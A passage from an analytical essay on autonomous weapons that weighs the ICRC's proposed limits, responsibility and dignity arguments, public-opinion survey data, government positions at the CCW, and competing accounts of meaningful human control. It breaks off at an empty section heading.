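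The Phalanx would pass most of these tests easily when a warship uses it against missiles on the open sea. The Harpy's targets are military by nature, but its users would have to keep its flights short and away from where civilians live. A Kargu-2 that chose its own targets among retreating fighters would be illegal, and so would a sentry gun that fired on people without approval. The Molniya that exploded in Zaporizhzhia would also be illegal if it really was searching for a propane tank at a petrol station. The rules would not affect most guided FPV drones in Ukraine, since the ICRC does not count a drone as an autonomous weapon if its software only locks on to a target someone has already chosen.

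According to the ICRC, these limits are close to what most armies already do, including having an operator who keeps watch and can intervene. The ICRC believes that existing law implies many of the limits, but that states disagree about which ones.

The closest precedent is the landmine, which the ICRC and UNODA both count as a crude autonomous weapon. States restricted mines in 1980 and tightened the rules in 1996. In 1997 most of them went further and banned mines designed to be set off by people, while mines aimed at vehicles remained legal. The ICRC's preferred model is the 1995 ban on blinding lasers, which came before any army had fielded them. It is too late to ban autonomous weapons in general before they are fielded, and it may be getting late for anti-personnel ones, if the reports from Chasiv Yar are true.

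### Surrender and injury

Article 41 of Additional Protocol I, part of the laws of war, prohibits attacking anyone who clearly expresses an intention to surrender, or who is unconscious or too badly hurt to defend themselves. A soldier can gain this protection within seconds, and keeps it as long as they do nothing hostile and do not try to escape.

The ICRC doubts that a target profile can recognise when soldiers are surrendering or wounded. Soldiers have no single agreed way to surrender. Belgium and France treat a white flag as surrender, for example, while Canada and the United States treat it as a request to talk. A soldier laying down a rifle and one about to raise it may look much the same to a sensor. Wounded soldiers may lie still, thrash about in pain or crawl towards the enemy for help. The person who launched the weapon cannot make up for its failures, because they do not know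 whom it will find or what the target will be doing, so on this account nobody makes the judgement that the law requires. The ICRC adds that an army using such weapons in large numbers could break the rule against fighting so as to leave no survivors.

In *Twenty Seconds to Comply*, the philosopher Robert Sparrow (2015) distinguishes finding a soldier from understanding what the soldier is doing. A machine might find one by looking for a human-sized heat signature within half a metre of a radar reflection typical of a firearm. To recognise surrender, it would have to notice that the soldier had dropped the weapon, left cover and raised both hands, and then work out what this meant in the circumstances. Sparrow expected this to remain difficult for perhaps several decades, but not impossible, since a good enough machine could in theory do whatever people can. Computer vision has improved greatly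 since he wrote, which weakens his point about noticing these actions more than his point about interpreting them in context.

A defence of autonomous weapons, *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025), answers that this standard is stricter than the law. Article 41 requires soldiers to express their surrender clearly, so attackers do not have to guess their intentions. The recognised signals usually involve giving up the means to fight, such as laying down arms and raising hands. According to the paper, machines can recognise these signals, and some systems already do.

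The article's argument about the wounded relies on the rule that courts judge attackers by the information reasonably available to them. An infantryman clearing a trench can hear a man screaming and see that he is unarmed, so the infantryman must hold his fire. A distant artillery crew cannot know this, so it breaks no law if its shell hits the same man. It would be odd to hold every autonomous weapon to the infantryman's standard.

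That works well for artillery but much less well for small drones. The pilot of an FPV drone often watches the target until the last moments, and soldiers in Ukraine have surrendered to piloted drones. An army that replaces the pilot with software unable to recognise surrender loses information it used to have. The ICRC makes the related point about civilians that an army cannot excuse its failure to call off a strike by saying its autonomous weapon was too fast, if another weapon would have left time for a person to do so. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* also concedes that attackers who cannot recognise incapacitated enemies must be limited to attacking people who are clearly not incapacitated. This condition is hard to meet because an unconscious soldier gives no signal.

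Part of the disagreement can be tested. If a weapon recognised surrender and injury as reliably as drone pilots do, including at night and in smoke, this argument against it would be much weaker. Until someone demonstrates such a weapon, the ICRC has the better case on small drones that hunt people.

The argument also applies to weapons outside the ban it is meant to support. A warship can surrender by lowering its flag, and a weapon that the ICRC would allow to attack warships might miss the signal. Sparrow distinguishes weapons on a "tight leash", which have little opportunity to act independently between release and impact, from those on a "long leash". He worries much more about the second kind, because their targets have more time to surrender. This is a reason to limit how long any autonomous weapon operates, including one that attacks only objects.

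### Strikes that nobody intended

In an earlier article, *Killer Robots* (2007), Sparrow imagined an autonomous aircraft that bombs a column of soldiers who have laid down their weapons. He asked who could fairly take the blame. The programmers may have warned that the machine would sometimes act unpredictably. The commander gave a lawful order and did not choose those soldiers. Punishing the machine is pointless, because it cannot suffer. Sparrow held that a just war requires someone to be answerable for the deaths in it, so he concluded that it is wrong to use a weapon if nobody can fairly answer for what it does. Philosophers call this absence of anyone to hold responsible a *responsibility gap*.

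An obvious answer is that the commander who chose to launch is responsible. We already hold officers responsible for the risks they take, such as firing an erratic missile near a village. The ICRC itself largely agrees. It insists that a human always decides to launch, and that those who plan, decide on or carry out an attack remain accountable for judging whether it is lawful. Its legal paper does not address how courts would hold them to account in practice.

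Defenders of Sparrow can reply that answering for a launch is different from being guilty of a particular killing. War crimes usually require some form of intent or knowledge. Suppose an officer sends a well-tested weapon to find rocket launchers in an area that appears empty, and it attacks a family's lorry. The officer neither wanted nor expected this, so a court might find no crime. The state might pay compensation, but no individual would be punished. But the same is true when a shell with a faulty fuse lands on a house, and few people think this makes artillery immoral.

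The responsibility gap matters most when users cannot tell how a weapon will behave. If testers have measured how often it mistakes lorries for launchers, an officer who uses it near lorries has accepted a known risk and can answer for it. If nobody can estimate the risk, the officer can honestly say that the result was unforeseeable. The ICRC's proposed ban on unpredictable weapons would deal with this by making it unlawful to use such a weapon, whether or not the officer foresaw a particular death. Sparrow's argument therefore gives good support to that ban, but much less to a ban on anti-personnel weapons that behave predictably.

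### Death by sorting

Christof Heyns, then the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, argued in a 2013 report to the Human Rights Council that it might be wrong to let an autonomous weapon kill people even if it recognised every surrender and an officer was accountable for all its strikes. He thought a decision to take a life should leave room for a person to deliberate, and that machines, which have no morality and cannot die, should not have the power to make it.

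The philosopher Peter Asaro had made a related argument in 2012. He held that a correct result is not enough to justify a killing, because a person must also have considered the reasons for it. Similarly, a program that always reached the right verdict in criminal trials would still not give the accused a hearing. A weapon that kills people who match a sensor pattern sorts them much as a factory machine sorts damaged fruit, without anyone considering whether each person should die.

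But many people killed in war die without anyone having considered their deaths in this way. Artillery crews fire at map coordinates without knowing anything about the individuals they hit, and it is hard to see how this shows those individuals more respect than a machine would. Insisting on a human decision for the sake of dignity would also mean more civilian deaths if an autonomous weapon killed fewer civilians than the alternatives.

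The ICRC is sceptical that this would happen. It notes that promoters often say new weapons will be more precise and humane, yet today's most technologically advanced conflicts have brought "widespread and indiscriminate devastation". That is a fair reason to distrust the promise, but it doesn't show that the promise is false, because it includes no comparison between autonomous weapons and other weapons in similar attacks.

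Someone who shares Asaro's view could also say that the artillery crew's commander has at least decided that this place is worth attacking now, and could have decided otherwise after thinking about who was there. When a weapon searches for people, no one makes that decision about any particular victim. The difference is real, but it is small when the commander knows almost nothing about who is there.

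Field tests will not settle whether the difference matters enough to justify a ban, because that is a moral question. Supporters of a permanent ban on anti-personnel weapons still need something like the dignity argument, because better software could eventually resolve the worry about surrender. Stop Killer Robots complains that the GGE has come to focus on whether weapons comply with international law, and wants negotiators to also treat weapons that target people as an ethical problem.

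### What the public thinks

Supporters of a ban often appeal to public opinion. A legal reason for doing so is the Martens Clause in the Geneva Conventions, which preserves the protection people have under the "principles of humanity" and the "dictates of public conscience".

The best recent evidence comes from *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026), for which Ipsos surveyed 9,000 adults online, 1,000 in each of nine countries, between late January and early March 2026. Respondents rated six military uses of AI from 1 ("not at all appropriate") to 7 ("completely appropriate"). The uses ranged from analysing satellite images to a defence system that finds and destroys enemy units without human intervention. Respondents also rated, from 1 to 7, how far they agreed that machines should never make life-and-death decisions without human control.

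| Country | Analysing satellite images | Destroying enemy units without human intervention | Agreement that machines should never decide on life and death without human control |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 5.08 | 3.89 | 6.13 |
| Germany | 5.33 | 4.15 | 6.17 |
| Finland | 5.04 | 4.22 | 6.12 |
| United States | 5.22 | 4.31 | 6.05 |
| France | 5.39 | 4.42 | 6.12 |
| Italy | 5.19 | 4.65 | 6.14 |
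| Spain | 5.30 | 4.87 | 6.09 |
| China | 5.50 | 4.98 | 5.49 |
| Taiwan | 5.40 | 5.06 | 5.71 |

The autonomous system was the least popular of the six uses in every country, but its average fell below 4, the middle of the scale, only in the United Kingdom. The averages in the last column are much higher, so many people must have endorsed a strict principle and then given a fairly tolerant rating to a system that seems to break it. Perhaps they felt that soldiers who switch on a defence system are still in control of it, or they may have reacted differently to "life and death" than to "enemy units". Supporters and opponents of restrictions could both cite this survey accurately.

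Respondents who were more morally opposed to lethal autonomy tended to rate the autonomous system lower, but general optimism about AI was more strongly associated with ratings. Jungherr and colleagues found that a typical difference between respondents in moral opposition (one standard deviation) was associated with a rating about 0.17 points lower. An equivalent difference in how beneficial respondents thought AI was for society was associated with a rating about 0.74 points higher. The researchers had not planned this analysis in advance.

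The survey is a poor test of the ICRC's proposal. The question described a *defence* system, and "enemy units" could mean tanks or people, so nobody rated a weapon designed specifically to find and attack people. Jungherr and colleagues expect that moral opposition would affect answers more if the question described an offensive weapon. They did not survey Ukraine, Russia or Israel. In France, 28.5 percent of respondents said they could not assess any of the six uses, compared with 6.6 percent in China. People who rated none of the uses tended to be more opposed to lethal autonomy on principle, so the averages in the table probably overstate support somewhat.

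These results suggest that many voters would tolerate a ban, but public opinion cannot establish whether a drone will recognise a wounded soldier, or whether Asaro is right about what we owe the people we kill. The survey is also mixed evidence of the public conscience referred to in the Martens Clause. The near-universal agreement with the principle helps the campaigners, but ratings between 4 and 5 for an actual system suggest unease more than revulsion.

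## The case that existing law is enough

The United States and Russia oppose the treaty that the ICRC wants. Their opposition kept the CCW's November 2026 review conference from agreeing to negotiate one, according to *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (Jurist, 2026). *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome* (Le Poidevin, 2026) reports that India and Turkey, like the United States, prefer guidelines to a treaty. IHL already prohibits attacks on civilians, surrendering soldiers and the wounded, so opponents of a treaty ask what a new rule would add.

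### What the governments say

In a 2024 submission to the UN Secretary-General, the United States said its definition of an autonomous weapon describes systems like Aegis and the Phalanx, which armed forces have used for decades "without controversy". On this view, states have already shown that they can use such weapons lawfully. Russia complained in 2018 that the Geneva talks were speculative because no such weapons were operating. The definition it proposed in 2024 covers only a "fully autonomous unmanned technical means other than ordnance" that works without any operator involvement. A drone that blows itself up is arguably ordnance, so this definition might leave out both the Harpy and the AI version of the Molniya.

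The governments also disagree about the word "control". American policy requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" and avoids the phrase "meaningful human control". The United States gives the example of an operator who reflexively presses a button to approve every strike the software recommends, and so has control of the weapon but exercises hardly any judgement. Software can also take control away from people and still do what they want, as when a US Air Force system takes over an aircraft that is about to hit the ground and hands it back once it is safe. The distinction between judgement and control is a good one, but the United States sets no minimum for "appropriate", because it thinks the right level varies with the weapon and the situation. When other states proposed "context-appropriate human judgment and control", it objected that this was a new term and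 not a requirement of IHL, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*, a newsletter that follows the talks.

Russia accepts the word "control" but wants each state to decide what form control takes. Its list of acceptable methods includes limits on target types and on the duration, area and scale of use, which are close to the limits the ICRC wants. The list also includes reliable design, realistic testing, trained operators, the ability to intervene and factory supervision. A state could therefore choose only factory supervision and call it human control.

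Russia also says that an operator or a higher-level control system should be able to change what the weapon is doing or switch it off. The Molniya that exploded in Zaporizhzhia had no antenna for communicating with an operator, so no operator could have switched it off in flight. Perhaps Russia regards the drone as ordnance or does not follow its own standard.

Turkey stated its view on 4 September 2026, a few hours before the GGE adopted its report. According to the United Nations transcript, its delegate said that the references to control and human judgement "do not establish new legal standards beyond existing IHL" and do not require constant direct control in every phase of a weapon's use. Turkey also said that the Group's work should not become a step towards a binding treaty. This is hard to reconcile with Turkey's paper on military AI from the previous year, *Submission of views on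 the Opportunities and Challenges*. The paper said that responsibility "could be uncertain" if an AI system mistakenly caused civilian deaths, which would leave at least one gap in existing law, and suggested clarifying responsibility in national and international law.

The United States does want a written text, and in 2023 it and six allies proposed draft articles that would forbid, among other things, designing an autonomous weapon to target civilians or to carry out attacks for which its commanders and operators would not be responsible. *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots* (Edwards, 2026) describes an American paper of 4 November 2026 that proposed five more years of expert work on a non-binding instrument. Russia said in 2024 that it was too early to negotiate even "rules of behaviour". In 2025, it also rejected "predictability, reliability, traceability, explainability"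 as concepts with no general relation to law, although the American legal argument depends on at least the first two.

### What the officer has to know

Critics of autonomous weapons often ask whether a machine could ever weigh civilian harm against military advantage. The United States answers that it does not have to, because the law places that duty on the people who use the weapon, just as it does with an artillery shell. The weapon has to work well enough, in the place where they use it, for their decision to be lawful.

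The United States' *Implementing International Humanitarian Law in the Use of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2019) applies this to three uses of a weapon:

- An officer fires at an air-defence system they have already found, and the missile's software recognises its radar. The United States sees almost no new legal question here.
- Software assesses a possible target and a person decides whether to attack. Whether the person may rely on the software depends on how often it mistakes civilian objects for military ones, what other evidence there is and how urgent the decision is.
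- An officer switches on a weapon against targets that nobody has found yet, such as rockets that might be fired at a vehicle. The officer must intend to hit only military targets, have good reason to expect the weapon to pick them out, and judge that the civilian harm will not be excessive. Warnings, monitoring and self-destruct mechanisms may also be necessary.

The third use is the controversial one. The United States compares it to laying anti-tank mines, because the person who lays them does not know which tank will set them off. It also says that merely activating a weapon might not count as an attack, whereas the ICRC thinks the attack begins at that moment. On the American view, some precautions can therefore be taken after activation, for example by an operator who watches the weapon and stops it.

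Sari's point about verification is a strong objection to this. If attackers must verify the particular object, it is not enough that an officer intended to hit launchers and had a weapon that usually finds them. The objection matters little for incoming rockets, which are military whoever detects them, but it matters a lot for vehicles on a road. The American reply is that diligent reliance on the machine can be part of verification. Under the draft articles, whether it counts depends on the software's expected performance, the alternatives and the urgency. An officer who had time to check a target but left the check to the weapon might therefore break the law.

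To estimate how often a weapon's matches will be wrong, the officer needs to know which vehicles are likely to be in the area as well as the weapon's error rate. Suppose it recognises 90 percent of rocket launchers and mistakes 1 percent of lorries for launchers. On a road with two launchers and 10 lorries, it would on average match 1.8 launchers and 0.1 lorries, so about one match in 20 would be wrong. If there were 200 lorries instead, it would on average match 1.8 launchers and two lorries, so more than half of its matches would be wrong.

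The same weapon could be acceptable on one road and terrible on another, which helps the American case against banning types of weapon. But it also means the officer needs an up-to-date estimate of the traffic and an error rate that still holds in that day's light and weather. Human Rights Watch complains that the GGE's final text dropped its references to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. According to a United Nations transcript, the Chair told delegates a few days later that the report still requires that people can understand a weapon's use and anticipated effects in different circumstances. That requirement overlaps with some of what was dropped, but it gives the officer less to demand from the manufacturer.

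### Reviews that nobody else sees

Michael Schmitt, a scholar of the laws of war and former US Air Force lawyer, argued in 2013 that critics were confusing the question of whether anyone could ever use a weapon lawfully with the question of whether a particular attack with it is lawful. A missile that is too inaccurate to fire at a base in a city may be lawful against troops in an empty desert. Similarly, a weapon that cannot tell soldiers from civilians might be lawful where there are no civilians. Schmitt considered a ban premature. He thought that weapons reviews should stop the weapons that nobody could use lawfully, and that commanders should answer for how they use the rest.

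Reviews are hard to rely on because outsiders cannot tell whether they work. Russia stresses that Article 36, which requires them, does not prescribe a method or oblige states to publish their results. It opposes a common procedure for autonomous weapons, though it would accept a voluntary exchange of good practice. The public has no way to find out whether Russia reviewed the Molniya's targeting software, or how carefully.

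A treaty would not solve this completely, because armies will not show their software to their enemies. Turkey has insisted that nothing in the GGE report requires states to share source code or training data. Still, a ban on certain target profiles would give investigators evidence to look for in wreckage, such as the target-recognition code they say they found in Zaporizhzhia. Under existing law, investigators can only use that code to begin asking what the Russian officers knew and intended.

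### Machines that can wait

The humanitarian case for autonomy starts from how badly people can behave in battle. Soldiers under fire often shoot back at once, because waiting may get them killed. The United States' *Humanitarian benefits of emerging technologies* (2018) argues that sending a robot ahead of them could give them time to find out who is shooting and whether civilians are nearby. The robot can be put at risk because nobody dies if the enemy destroys it. Automatic defences against rockets can also give commanders time to consider their response.

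The roboticist Ronald Arkin made the fullest version of this argument around 2009. He pointed out that a machine need not protect itself and does not get angry or frightened. He cited a US Army survey from the Iraq war in which about a tenth of soldiers and marines reported mistreating civilians or damaging their property unnecessarily. He also designed an "ethical governor", software that would block any attack that broke its programmed rules. Arkin was more cautious than the governments that now make similar arguments. He expected machines to outperform soldiers only in narrow missions, and he supported a moratorium until researchers had shown that machines could do so.

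Patience does not depend on autonomy, however. Pilots of remotely controlled robots can also wait, because they are away from the fighting, and they still make the decision themselves. The scouts in the American paper include remotely piloted aircraft. Autonomy helps when jamming cuts the link, but the self-targeting drones now appearing in Ukraine are cheap, fly one way and have limited power, so they cannot wait for long. A drone that could hold fire and return to base would fit Arkin's argument much better.

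The absence of emotion also has a drawback. Russia says autonomous weapons can reduce harm that results from an operator's errors, mental or physical state, and "moral, religious, and ethical attitudes". Moral attitudes are an odd thing to include, because they also lead some soldiers to refuse to shoot civilians. Arkin's governor might also block such an attack, but only if the army programs it to.

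Lieber Institute's *No New Rules Needed* (2026) reports that short-range drones killed 577 civilians in Ukraine in 2025 and injured 3,288, a 120 percent increase in such casualties over 2024. Some of the attacks were deliberate. The article treats Russia's conduct as evidence against the claim that AI improves compliance with the law. That evidence is weak, because people still chose most of the targets and the number of drones was also growing. The record is much better evidence that an accurate weapon with a human operator does not protect civilians from an army that wants to attack them, and a treaty on autonomous weapons would not protect them either.

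### Hitting a target and choosing one

The best evidence for the humanitarian case comes from guided weapons. During the Vietnam War, American aircraft flew hundreds of sorties against the Thanh Hoa bridge over seven years before destroying it with a handful of laser-guided bombs. The United States cites this example to argue that guidance reduces the number of bombs that miss their target. An accurate weapon can also carry less explosive. One missile then under development had a 10-pound warhead and was meant to land within a metre of its target.

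But people had chosen the bridge, and accuracy against a chosen target is no evidence that the target was lawful. Suppose an army launches 100 drones at 100 vehicles, 10 of which are civilian vehicles mistaken for military ones. If 15 percent of the drones hit, roughly the rate without guidance in Ukraine, they will hit one or two civilian vehicles and 13 or 14 military ones. If guidance raises the hit rate to 75 percent, they will hit seven or eight civilian vehicles and about 67 military ones. In both cases, one hit in 10 is on a civilian vehicle. Guidance has a real benefit, because the army needs fewer drones to do the same military damage and far fewer of them miss and explode near bystanders. But it also makes each mistaken choice of target more deadly.

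One example in the American paper, the CBU-105, comes closer to a machine choosing its own targets. This bomb releases smaller munitions that use sensors to find and attack individual armoured vehicles instead of scattering explosives over the area. The United States also argues that a weapon able to recognise enemy forces entering an area could be more discriminating than a minefield or an artillery barrage, and that using it might even count as a legal precaution. It fears that new bans would leave armies using "dumb" weapons.

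This is the most convincing part of the humanitarian case, but it depends on what the autonomous weapon replaces. An autonomous weapon could easily distinguish targets better than an artillery barrage. A piloted drone is much harder to beat, since its operator may see a child get out of a targeted car.

A good test would have people and machines find military vehicles among civilian ones under the same field conditions, at the same distances, in smoke and bad light, with decoys and an opponent trying to fool them. The testers would know what each object was and count how often each group attacked a civilian, missed a military target, or failed to stop when someone surrendered or a bystander arrived. They should also test people working with the software, because that is the most likely alternative to full autonomy.

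Very little evidence of this kind has been published. The American papers contain no comparison of error rates, and the Ukrainian hit rates measure strikes on targets that pilots had already chosen. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that soldiers in the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps correctly identified a tank 84 percent of the time, compared with about 60 percent for Project Maven's software, or around 30 percent in snow. That is the right sort of comparison, but it covered image analysis rather than a weapon in combat, and computer vision has improved since. Armies may have better results that they keep secret.

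Governments nevertheless speak as if the matter were settled. Russia calls it "common knowledge" that autonomous weapons can outperform human operators and make fewer errors. The American paper quoted by Edwards states that existing practice "demonstrates" that appropriate autonomous functions can reduce the risk to civilians. These claims are reasonable for guidance and missile defence, but nobody has published evidence that weapons that search for people or vehicles among civilians do better or worse than human operators.

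### Speed, jamming and rivals

Militaries also want autonomy because human operators are sometimes too slow or too far away. The need for speed strongly justifies the Phalanx, and the risk of jamming strongly justifies terminal guidance, but the ICRC's proposal would place few restrictions on either.

The military argument is harder to answer when jamming cuts the link before the pilot has found a target. The army then has to send a weapon that searches for targets on its own, use a different kind of weapon or give up the attack. Under the ICRC's proposal, a weapon searching on its own could not look for infantry or ordinary lorries, which would be a serious loss for Ukraine.

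Breaking Defense (2023) describes an American fear that a treaty would disadvantage only the countries that comply with it. The law professors Kenneth Anderson and Matthew Waxman argued in 2012 and 2013 that a ban would probably fail, partly because weapons would become autonomous in small steps. They wanted the United States and its allies to develop common standards from existing law, and to be fairly open about how they did so, rather than simply leave the law as it was. Their proposal is close to the American position in Geneva and far from the Russian one.

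The United States adds that states could adopt and update non-binding rules faster, and that a treaty would create separate legal regimes for the countries that ratified it. But an enemy that would break a treaty is unlikely to respect a guideline. The advantage of a guideline is that a state can abandon it more easily if its enemy cheats, but this also makes it less reassuring to the enemy.

The ICRC (2026) replies that early bans can work, and cites the ban on blinding lasers. That was an easier case, because armies had little need for them and many other ways to fight. The 1997 ban on anti-personnel mines is a closer comparison. The United States, Russia and China never joined, but most other countries did and gave up their mines. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland decided that they could no longer do without mines and left the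 treaty. A ban on autonomous weapons that Russia refused to join could change what most armies buy, but Russia's neighbours would have the same reason to leave it.

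## Rival accounts of what human control requires

Supporters and opponents of a treaty can both endorse human control because they mean different things by it. A captain who sets the criteria for Aegis and then switches it to Auto-Special has kept control by some accounts but not others.

### A phrase that anyone could accept

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from *Killer Robots* (2013), a paper by Article 36, a British campaign group named after the treaty article on weapons reviews. The British government had promised that weapons would always be under human control. Yet a 2011 Ministry of Defence document said it would be "only a small technical step" for an unmanned aircraft to fire based on its own sensors, and that this would be legal if the system could apply the laws of war. The group wanted the government to explain what its promise ruled out.

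The group proposed three requirements for each individual attack. The people responsible must have adequate information about the area, the reasons for treating an object as a target and the likely effects. A person must start the attack by a positive action. Those who assess the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for the outcome. The group added that setting the limits of a mission is not enough, since somebody would do that for any autonomous weapon. Two months later, a British minister offered something very similar as reassurance, saying in a debate that a person is always "involved in setting the parameters" when defensive systems operate automatically (Parallel Parliament, *Lethal Autonomous Robotics*, 2013).

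The phrase spread quickly. Heyns told the Human Rights Council that people should keep "meaningful control over weapons of war", according to IBTimes UK's *UK Stance on Autonomous Killer Robots is 'Meaningless' says Campaign Group*. Many states welcomed the idea at a CCW meeting in May 2014. UNIDIR's *The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2014), a paper from the UN's disarmament research institute, explains that the phrase appealed partly because diplomats could use it without technical knowledge or predictions of what machines would be able to do.

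People could interpret the phrase "meaningful human control" as they liked. Some took it to mean that a person watches the weapon and makes every decision to attack, while others took it to mean that the weapon is well designed and behaves predictably, without anyone approving individual strikes. Campaigners could therefore hope that the phrase would rule out autonomous weapons, and governments could say that their own weapons already complied. People also began to drop the words "over individual attacks" from the end of the phrase, so it was often unclear whether they wanted control of the weapon, of its most important functions or of each use of it.

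UNIDIR did not think "meaningful human control" necessarily needed a precise definition, because the laws of war already rely on undefined terms such as "unnecessary suffering". The researcher Merel Ekelhof wrote in *Moving Beyond Semantics on Autonomous Weapons* (2019) that "nobody knows what the concept actually means in practice". Cook, in *Taming Killer Robots*, supports the standard but calls it "useless, and potentially harmful" until someone says what it requires.

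### Two hours over enemy radars

Suppose an officer wants to clear a path for aircraft and launches a loitering munition with one warhead, much like the Harpy, into a square 20 kilometres on each side. It will search for up to two hours and dive on the first radar whose signal matches one in its library. If it finds none, it will destroy itself. It has no radio link, so nobody can monitor it or call it back.

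The square could be desert, where reconnaissance that morning found three air-defence radars and no civilians. Or it could be farmland with villages and a main road, where the officer knows only that enemy radars have been operating.

The main danger is to people near the radar, since few civilian objects transmit in the same way. If the radar stands beside the road and the explosion endangers anyone within 50 metres, a car travelling at 36 kilometres an hour spends 10 seconds within that distance. The chance that a car is there when the munition hits is about 1 in 60 if six cars pass each hour, and about 1 in 6 if 60 do. An officer who does not know how busy the road is cannot judge whether the attack is proportionate.

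A strike two hours after launch is more dangerous than one after five minutes only because people and vehicles can move in the meantime. A car travelling at 40 kilometres an hour can cross the square in half an hour, so a column of refugees that was far from the area at launch could be beside the radar well before the munition runs out of fuel. The enemy could also have moved the radar into a village.

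### A person present at the attack

The roboticist Noel Sharkey gave the strictest account. In work published from 2014 onwards, he ranked human supervision of weapons in five levels:

1. A person deliberates about a target before starting any attack.
2. Software lists possible targets and a person chooses which to attack.
3. Software selects a target and a person must approve it.
4. Software selects a target and a person has a limited time to veto the attack.
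5. Software selects a target and attacks without human involvement.

Sharkey wanted weapons to stay at the first of his five levels of control, where a person selects the target and starts the attack. He would accept the second, where a program lists targets and a person chooses among them, if the person deliberated over the list. He rejected the other three, including the third, where a program selects the target and a person must approve it. He did not think a human in the loop was enough, because people tend to approve what a machine proposes.

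Sharkey co-founded the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC), which set similar minimum standards in 2014. ICRAC wanted commanders to have "full contextual and situational awareness" of the place they are attacking, and to notice and respond to anything that changes after they plan the attack. It also wanted them to have time to deliberate and a way to suspend or abort the attack quickly.

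The radar-hunting munition is at level five, so it fails Sharkey's standard over both the desert and the farmland. Adding a radio link and a veto would only move it to level four. Sharkey would require the officer to see the radar and its surroundings and have time to think before deciding whether to attack it.

Some campaigners build a similar view into their definitions. *Killer Robots and the Concept of Meaningful Human Control* (2016), by Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic, describes fully autonomous weapons as ones that select and engage targets without meaningful human control. By this definition, a fully autonomous weapon lacks such control however well the officer knew the area.

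Article 36's position is less clear. The officer cannot say why the munition will pick a particular radar, because none has been chosen at launch, and the group insists that setting a mission's limits is not enough. But it also accepts that one attack can include several target objects. An essay from the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law, by someone who helped develop the idea, says that the earliest version did not require physical control of the weapon. A ten-minute flight over one known radar site might therefore count as a single attack under human control, but a two-hour flight over 400 square kilometres probably would not, because a person would need to reconsider the target and its surroundings.

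### Deciding enough in advance

*Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems* (Horowitz and Scharre, 2015) starts from how militaries use existing weapons. A fighter pilot who fires at an aircraft beyond visual range relies entirely on sensors and computers and may have only seconds to decide, but most people would say that the pilot is in control. Someone who presses a button whenever a light comes on also fires a weapon, but has very little control because they know nothing about what they are attacking or why.

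From such cases Horowitz and Scharre drew three components:

- Operators make informed, conscious decisions about using the weapon.
- They have enough information about the target, the weapon and the context to make sure that what they are doing is lawful.
- Designers have tested the weapon, and operators have trained with it, well enough to ensure effective control.

None of these requires anyone to be able to stop the attack. Horowitz and Scharre reject ICRAC's demand for full awareness of the target area, because commanders have lacked it "since at least the invention of the catapult".

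On this account, whether the officer in the radar example is in control depends on what the officer knows. An officer who has trained with the munition and seen the morning's reconnaissance is in control when using it over the desert. The officer in the example is not in control when using it over the farmland, but another officer with the same munition might be if they knew where the villages were and how busy the road was.

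This makes the account practical, but it also makes it depend on disputed readings of the law. An officer who has not located a radar fails the account's test if the ICRC is right that verification must finish before launch, but might pass if Sari is right that some verification can happen after launch.

The ICRC and the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) developed a more detailed account after a workshop in June 2019. In *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, Boulanin, Davison and colleagues (2020) argue that the basic problem is that the weapon's surroundings trigger the strike, so the user does not know exactly what it will hit, where or when. The user also cannot make the judgements the law requires from sensor readings alone, because no numerical threshold defines excessive civilian harm. Those judgements also depend on circumstances that can change after launch.

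Boulanin and colleagues would compensate by combining three kinds of control. Users can limit the weapon itself, by restricting its targets, area and operating time and making it shut down if something goes wrong. They can control its surroundings, for example by using it only where there are no civilians or keeping civilians out during the attack. They can also supervise it and intervene where necessary. The ICRC's current treaty proposal relies on the same kinds of limits.

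With no radio link, the officer has given up supervision and must rely entirely on the first two kinds of control. Radars are a suitably narrow type of target, and the munition destroys itself after two hours. Those limits may be enough over an empty desert if nobody is likely to arrive in that time, but not over the farmland, where the officer cannot be reasonably certain about the effects. Cutting the flight to ten minutes would help, but only if the officer had also just looked at the road.

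Boulanin and colleagues also report that experts at the workshop disagreed about whether these limits will always be needed. Some thought better technology could eventually replace them. Others thought the law requires people to make the judgements about value and context, however good the machine becomes. If the munition could recognise a bus and delay its dive until the bus had passed, the first group might let it fly over the farmland, but the second would still want the officer to know what was there.

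### Reasons and responsibility

In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) asked what makes people responsible for ordinary actions. They drew on the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, who held that responsible people act in a way that responds to reasons. By contrast, someone with a severe phobia of open spaces may see that they ought to go outside to help a stranger, but stay indoors because seeing this has too little influence on what they do.

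Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's first condition, *tracking*, requires the people and machines involved, taken together, to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the relevant people and to the facts that bear on those reasons. The test is what would have happened if the facts had been different, for example whether the attack would have gone ahead if children had been at the target.

A system can produce good results without meeting this condition. One image classifier appeared to distinguish wolves from huskies, but it was detecting snow and would have labelled a husky in the snow as a wolf. This happened because most of the wolf photographs had been taken in winter landscapes.

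The munition responds only to a radar signal. In the desert that may be good enough, because the main question is whether an object is an enemy radar. Over the farmland it is not, because the munition would dive whether or not a bus had stopped beside the radar. On this account, people can also meet the condition by changing the surroundings, such as by giving driverless cars their own lanes. Closing the road for two hours would have a similar effect, but an officer attacking enemy territory can rarely do that.

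The second condition is *tracing*. At least one person involved in designing or using the weapon must be able to understand both what it can do and that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects. Suppose the engineers know that the munition cannot detect civilians but assume that dealing with this is the army's job. The officer accepts responsibility but, because of poor training, believes that the munition avoids villages. Neither the engineers nor the officer meets the condition, so nobody is in control, even if the munition happens to hit a radar in an empty field.

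This account explains why the officer's knowledge matters without requiring anyone to hold a switch. But Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say that people can agree on tracking as a condition and still disagree about which reasons count and how reliably a system must respond to them. Control also does not make an attack right. An officer who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon to commit a war crime may satisfy both conditions, because the weapon is doing what the officer wants.

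### Control spread over many people

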